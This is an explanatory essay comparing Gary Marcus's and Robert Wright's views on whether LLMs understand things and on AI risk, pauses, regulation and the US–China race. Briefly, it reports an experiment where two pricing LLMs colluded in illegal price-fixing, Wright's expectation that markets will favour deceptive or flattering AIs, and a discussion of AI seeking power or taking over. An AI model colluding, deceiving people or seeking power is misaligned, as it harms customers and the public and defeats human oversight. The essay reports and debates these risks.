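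The best reply is that the chatbot was doing the sum without writing out the steps. It normally wrote its answer from left to right and couldn't go back, whereas carrying digits works from right to left. By the time of the conversation, ChatGPT could also write and run a short computer program, and one listener reported that it had correctly added two ten-digit numbers that way. Marcus's defenders answered that the program, a set of explicit rules, did the part the network couldn't. They were right about the calculation, but the network still had to work out which program to write.

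The elephant example was weaker. When asked to draw a room with no elephants, ChatGPT returned a picture of a room with an elephant, but it had passed the request to a separate image generator, DALL-E. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Melanie Mitchell described the same failure and said ChatGPT had assured her that there was no elephant. Arvind Narayanan explained that the chatbot couldn't see what the generator had produced. One of Wright's listeners accused Marcus of confusing the two systems, and another pointed out that GPT had no trouble writing a limerick without elephants. The picture shows that DALL-E handled the word "no" poorly, but it reveals almost nothing about LLMs.

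The Tesla wasn't an LLM either. According to listeners, Marcus described one that had driven into a jet, and one listener understood him to mean that the car didn't know what an airplane was and didn't expect to find one in its way. Marcus gave Greene a similar example, saying that Teslas had run into stopped emergency vehicles about ten times, though he didn't know whether the company had since fixed the problem. These crashes support his general view that neural networks do badly with rare situations. He also uses self-driving cars to explain why people overrate chatbots. He described a video of Google engineers testing an early self-driving car, who had been told to watch the road but stopped paying attention after about twenty minutes of good driving. Marcus thinks people do the same with an LLM after reading a few good answers.

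### Evidence for and against world models

Marcus says LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they relate that a system can reason with. His favourite example is chess, where the world is only a board, the pieces and the moves so far. LLMs are trained on the rules and many games, yet he told Greene that they still make illegal moves, and that a chess cartridge for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, can beat ChatGPT. He contrasted LLMs with his children, who learned from *Harry Potter* that people in that world can fly on broomsticks and worked out what else must be possible there.

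Greene offered a counterexample from a physics paper he had written with colleagues about a universe with extra dimensions, some of them with no difference between left and right. Before releasing the paper, he guided ChatGPT through the problem as he would a graduate student, and within about half an hour it had more or less reached their result. Marcus replied that other people still reported odd errors and that Greene had been there to guide it. He doubted that ChatGPT was absorbing all the assumptions of such a world, but said this was "an empirical question".

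Some of the best evidence for Wright comes from small models, because researchers can control all of the training text. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text about relationships among made-up people, such as father, son and friend. They gave a model a sentence about people who had never appeared in the training text, such as "A is the father of B", and had it complete "B is the son of". The model was right 13.5 percent of the time when the training text described each of 10,000 groups of people once, and 95 percent of the time when it described each group ten times in different words. The improvement with more data was sudden, and the researchers think the model had switched from memorising to using a rule.

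This is close to what Marcus said in 1998 was impossible for networks. He might reply that the new people weren't very new, since the researchers built every name from the same three lists of 100 invented first, middle and last names. The models also had trouble applying the rule to facts in memory. With 200,000 groups in the training text, they got less than 5 percent of such questions right, though they still applied the rule to new people in the prompt. Even models that had learned the rule did much worse when a question reversed the order of the names. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to predicting from left to right, because a type of language model that doesn't work in that order didn't have the problem.

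Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined their repaired models' internal activity, and the results were less encouraging for Wright. If a model stored "A is B" as a single fact, its internal activity for that fact and for the reverse should be more alike than its activity for two unrelated facts. In one of their two models, a fact and its reverse were about as alike as any two facts. In the other, they were about as alike as two different facts about the same person. The models seemed to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction. The tests could detect only simple (linear) relationships, and both models were far smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots.

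Vafa and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a model trained on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well but had not learned Newtonian mechanics. A model can predict a planet's next position from its past ones without representing the force that moves it, so good predictions don't prove that a model has learned the underlying mechanism. Wright argues that predicting text well requires some representation of meaning, and these results suggest that the representation could be patchier than a person's.

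### The Riemann hypothesis and the 2030 forecast

Marcus's supporters could say in 2024 that LLMs talked about mathematics well but did it badly, a claim that was plainly out of date by the end of 2026. De Toffoli and Duede list the main events in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI followed in September with a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October with hundreds of solutions to other open questions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers that many considered the most important open problem in mathematics.

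At dinner the night before, someone had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years away, and he said not to be sure of such things anymore, as he recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His title is a joke at the expense of people who still use the phrase "stochastic parrots". The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the Lean community certified it within a day, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). No human has read all of it, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

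De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that these don't. Even if they are right about the word "proof", their complaint is about what mathematicians understand, and doesn't settle what Claude understands. The important fact for Marcus's test is that the training data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy.

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but gave three reasons not to read too much into it. First, Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Second, the work depended on Lean, which Marcus counts as symbolic AI, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over many years. Third, a computer can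 check a proof but not most of what people do in medicine or business. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an astonishing feat that didn't carry over to much else.

His first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a passage McBurnett quotes. The second is half right. Lean can reject bad steps, which probably explains how such an enormous proof could be free of errors, but something still had to come up with the good ones. The third is the strongest. Marcus had told Greene that AI was doing best in mathematics and coding, where companies can generate as many practice problems as they like and check the answers automatically. On this view, companies have made the cloud bigger, and models will still do badly in areas where such practice isn't possible. This may be true, but then his view is less likely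 to fail his own test. If a proof that nobody had found can count as inside the cloud, Marcus needs to say in advance what would count as outside.

Marcus told Greene that the most impressive system he had seen was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which he describes as an LLM inside a symbolic "harness" of loops, conditions and other ordinary code. He thinks most of the gains of the past couple of years came from such symbolic additions rather than from making models bigger.

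Solving a famous problem doesn't answer his complaint about reliability, though. A system with a random 3 percent chance of a slip on any easy question would get five in a row right only about 86 percent of the time, even if it understood all of them. So unreliability is a good reason not to depend on a system, but it isn't always evidence that the system doesn't understand.

Marcus predicted in *Does AI Understand Things?* that by 2030 the field would regret having gone all in on transformers. That forecast has three years to run, but it looks doubtful because transformers still produce the ideas in the systems that proved these theorems. Those systems are hybrids of the general kind he has recommended since 2001, so he can fairly say that transformers didn't prove the theorems by themselves.

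## Where they agree and differ on AI risk and regulation

Early in their 2024 conversation, Wright and Marcus discussed whether Marcus's views on AI are paradoxical, since he says AI is overrated yet wants governments to regulate it roughly as they regulate medicines. If chatbots are as limited as he thinks, it may seem odd to fear them.

The two views are compatible, because the harm a system does depends on both how good it is and how people use it. A hiring program that wrongly rejects one good applicant in a hundred does little damage at a single small firm but a great deal if most large employers rely on it. Marcus used hiring as an example when Hendrix interviewed him about his book *Taming Silicon Valley* in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024). He thought a model probably wouldn't recommend a ballet dancer for a programming job, because few dancers had been programmers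 in the past. He complained that no law let outsiders audit such decisions.

Marcus also argued that people misuse generative AI for misinformation and phishing because it is so bad at getting facts right. This is only partly convincing. Errors that would ruin a medical chatbot don't bother a propagandist, who doesn't need the text to be true. But a perfectly accurate model could still write a good lie on request, so more reliable models wouldn't end this kind of harm.

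Wright worries more as AI gets better. He told Rozenshtein that AI could help someone make a bioweapon much worse than COVID, and that a self-replicating hacking program could spread between data centres and grow stronger. He also expects the market to favour deceptive AIs. He told Shapira, in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, that an author wouldn't want an AI agent to tell a publisher that nobody else had made an offer for the book. He cited an experiment in which two LLMs each set prices for one of two competing companies. They could communicate and had instructions to maximise profit, and they arrived at a price-fixing scheme that would break antitrust law.

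If models become more reliable, some of Marcus's concerns should shrink while Wright's grow. One listener commented on the page for Wright and Marcus's episode that pointing out the failures of current AI does little to answer people who fear a later, far more capable one. On Yascha Mounk's podcast, The Good Fight, Marcus argued that the industry is on the wrong path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but that such AI may eventually pose a serious threat to humanity.

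### Whether to slow down

In February 2024 Wright and Marcus also discussed whether people can and should slow AI development. Judging by one listener's objections, Wright thought a slowdown or pause was possible. The passage transcribed in *Does AI Understand Things?* comes from later in the hour, so it doesn't include Marcus's answer. Three days after the recording, *Sam Altman's Big, Bad Idea* (Wright, 2024) criticized the rush to build AI chips. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that every nation should build its own LLM, and Wright pointed out that this would make Huang even richer.

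Marcus had already supported a pause in March 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Two months later, Marcus told the Senate that the letter was aimed at systems like GPT-5, not at other AI research.

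In 2024 Marcus suggested a different kind of pause, by customers. He told Hendrix that if everyone stopped using generative AI for six months, companies would have to improve it, because so much of their value depends on what investors expect. He compared the pause to waiting for a car with seat belts and airbags, but he didn't expect enough people to join in.

Wright wants AI to advance slowly ("Slow, slow, slow", he told Shapira). He thinks it will disrupt jobs, education, family life, romance and mental health at about the same time, and that people need time to adapt even if each problem is manageable. When companies complain that a regulation would slow them down, he would like to be able to reply that this is "a feature, not a bug". Marcus is more concerned with the direction of AI development. He wants less money spent on today's chatbots and more on other kinds of AI, and he thinks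 this would produce better technology.

Wright would support a temporary pause in large training runs if enforcement were good enough that neither the US nor China suspected the other of cheating. He thinks a pause without such enforcement could make people nervous enough to demand pre-emptive strikes. When Shapira asked whether he would accept a treaty that allowed airstrikes on violators, Wright worried that this could itself be destabilising. He also pointed out that life would keep changing quickly during a pause, because people would still be finding uses for the AI they already had.

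The usual objection is that development would move elsewhere. The listener who disagreed with Wright in 2024 said that the whole world was trying to speed AI up, and that big companies absorb the cost of every new regulation and carry on. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued similarly in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that a tax on computing power would push investment abroad and discourage AI adoption most among smaller firms.

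Marcus (2024) responds to the point about small firms in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, an excerpt from his book. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that sandwich shops face far more regulation than AI companies and still open in large numbers. The comparison is a little unfair, since testing a powerful model could cost much more than a kitchen inspection. But very few small firms train such models, so a government could limit the expensive rules to the companies that do. Marcus adds that if a rushed product caused a disaster, the public reaction might set AI back by a decade or more, as arguably happened with nuclear power.

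Domestic rules don't address the worry that another country will go ahead with AI development anyway. Wright takes that worry more seriously than Marcus does, and it is one of his main reasons for wanting international agreements. If someone abroad used AI to start a pandemic, strict rules at home wouldn't protect people from it.

### National rules

Marcus has been much more specific than Wright about what governments should do. On 16 May 2023 he testified alongside Sam Altman before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He asked for a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, before companies release AI widely, and for an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them.

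Marcus's main argument for an agency is speed. He told Hendrix he had discussed this at the hearing with Senator Dick Durbin, who seemed to accept that the Senate is too slow to write a law for each new model. Marcus said nobody expects senators to study the trial data for the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and that AI likewise needs an expert body. He praised the Federal Trade Commission for using its existing powers against fraud, but thought the law had gaps. Defamation law, for example, usually considers intent, which a chatbot lacks when it falsely accuses someone of a crime.

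*Taming Silicon Valley*, published in September 2024, has a longer list of proposals. Marcus wants companies to disclose what they train their models on, partly so that artists and writers can be paid. Disclosure matters because the models can't identify the sources of their output. He and the artist Reid Southen had found, for example, that an image generator asked for an Italian plumber would draw Nintendo's Mario with no indication of where the picture came from. Marcus also wants independent oversight, and wants companies to be liable for harms that others now bear, such as scams that use cloned voices. He proposes tax incentives for AI that benefits society and public funding for research that the industry neglects.

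The last two proposals follow from his scientific views. Marcus thinks today's models are hard to control because of how they work, so he wants regulation to push companies towards a different design as well as to limit the damage. He compared the field to genetics in the 1920s, when researchers spent years looking for the protein that carried heredity, but it turned out that DNA carries it. A reader who thinks LLMs have improved more than Marcus expected could reject this comparison and still support the liability rules, the testing and the disclosure.

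Wright also wants governments to regulate AI, but he worries about who would hold the power. He told Rozenshtein that Donald Trump's presidency had at least drawn attention to the danger of giving the executive branch too much control over a powerful technology. That warning applies to Marcus's agency, which would need to be independent of the president to work as he intends. Like Marcus, Wright wants consumers to put pressure on companies, but he asks them to think about which AIs they choose rather than calling for a boycott. People tend to like an AI that flatters them, and he doubts this is good for them.

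### International bodies and China

In April 2023 Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, called in *The Economist* for an international agency for AI. The agency would be a neutral non-profit, supported by governments, companies and researchers, and would look for technical solutions and ways to govern AI. Marcus raised the idea of an international body again at the Senate hearing.

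Wright wants something broader, which he calls "global governance". He avoids the phrase "world government" because it suggests too much centralisation. He told Rozenshtein that if a single world authority became totalitarian, no rival would be left to oppose it. He wants to keep any arrangement as decentralised as possible and give every nation a say, and he thinks the US and China could do a lot between themselves.

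Wright's proposals depend on the US getting along with China, and he rejects the common argument that the US shouldn't regulate AI because it must win a race. He draws part of his case from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Suppose two nuclear powers both believe that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, and that progress will speed up near the end, so that a lead of two or three months will be decisive. The country that is behind then has a strong reason to act first, by a cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. Wright stresses that this could happen even if the beliefs are false.

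Wright says the paper didn't emphasise sabotage enough, but it is one of the paper's main subjects. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would deter both countries from racing, much as nuclear weapons deter attack. Wright is less confident that the situation would stay stable. Which of them is right depends largely on whether each country can tell how far ahead the other is, and AI systems are much harder to count than missiles.

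Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to reach superintelligence before authoritarian states do. Wright also thinks such a race could lead to authoritarian rule in the democracies themselves. He told Shapira that a headlong race would cause disorder at home, which often leads to authoritarian rule, as in Germany between the wars, and that AI would give an authoritarian leader very effective tools. In his interview with Lichtenberg, he called the race mentality a "suicidal ideology", though he believes Amodei is sincere.

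Nathan Labenz gave Wright the best case for racing to build powerful AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*. Making superintelligence safe may be so hard that people need powerful AI to help them do it. A company with a lead could then slow down at the critical moment, perhaps for three to six months in 2028 or 2029, without being overtaken. Labenz himself doubts that this plan would work. Wright answered that the lead would invite an attack, and that people should take more time now because the task is so delicate. He conceded that his own plan, which depends on better relations with China, also requires a lot to go right.

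Rozenshtein pressed Wright on this, saying that even the most hawkish people in Washington would like to cooperate with China if they could, and that the question is whether any institution could make cooperation last. Wright would rely partly on formal agreements and partly on what he calls "organic transparency", the knowledge countries gain about each other when their scientists and businesspeople mix. He also wants the US to stop trying to change other countries' governments, and doubts that China is trying to impose its system on the world.

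This is the weakest part of his programme. Friendly contact might reduce suspicion, but it is unlikely to reveal a secret training run. Labenz mentioned a more direct approach, in which chips would report their location and whether a data centre is training a model or just running one. These methods still need a lot of technical work, and China would have to agree to them.

Marcus also dislikes the talk of a race, but because he thinks people exaggerate what the winner would gain. In the excerpt from his book, he describes "Oh no, China will get to GPT-5 first" as a line that people have spread around Washington, and says GPT-5 probably won't change the world. Wright thinks the race is dangerous even if the gains are exaggerated. If Wright is correct, Marcus's attacks on hype could make the world a little safer, because governments that expect less from superintelligence have less reason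 to fight over it.

### Extinction and loss of control

In a June 2023 interview with the news agency AFP, Marcus said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now" (Taipei Times, 2023). He didn't find the scenarios concrete enough. He was more worried that companies were building systems they couldn't control well, which he thought posed many risks, though perhaps not to humanity's existence. In 2024 he told Hendrix that an AI takeover was not a pressing concern, though he couldn't call it impossible and was glad some people were studying it.

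Marcus suspects that companies talk about doom because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts from harms they don't know how to fix. He singled out Amodei, who had said that AI might kill everyone within a few years but, in Marcus's view, had done nothing to slow the race. Wright made a similar complaint two years later, after Anthropic said that AI might soon be able to improve itself and suggested studying what a slowdown would take. He asked Lichtenberg why a company that had been predicting this moment for years had no plan for it. Labenz told him that people had been working on the problem for years, but wasn't sure how much they had achieved.

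Wright takes the risk of human extinction from AI more seriously than he used to. In 2010 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Wright asked why an AI would want power, since people want it because they evolved to. He has since accepted that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI might seek it for that reason alone. He is much less sure than Yudkowsky that this will end in disaster, but he can no longer rule it out.

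Wright told Shapira that the chance of extinction within 100 years was about 4 or 5 percent. That is lower than the 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes much more, that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported from AI researchers. But he put the chance of things getting "really bad" in the next few decades above 50 percent, and thought a dystopia within about eight years was disturbingly likely. None of these numbers comes from a calculation, and "dystopia" could mean many things.

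Marcus and Wright disagree partly about who has the burden of proof. Marcus wants a plausible account of how AI could kill everyone, while Wright wants a good reason to think it won't. Marcus made his statements in 2023 and 2024 and Wright made his in 2026, when AI was much more capable, so the two men may disagree less than the quotations suggest.

### What governments have taken up

By December 2026 governments had adopted some of Marcus's less drastic proposals. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law makes companies wait for a regulator's approval, as drug companies must. The US government has moved somewhat closer to that idea, since the Trump administration now wants to review powerful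 models, after mocking the Biden administration's policy of doing so. When Rozenshtein interviewed Wright in June, the government and Anthropic were arguing over whether the company's Fable model was too dangerous to release. The government was worried about the model's abilities rather than its mistakes, because it feared that China or someone else would use the model for hacking.

After a summit in Beijing, the US and China agreed to talk about AI, though Wright noted that they seemed mainly concerned with hackers and other third parties. In November 2026 Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The two countries have not announced a pause.
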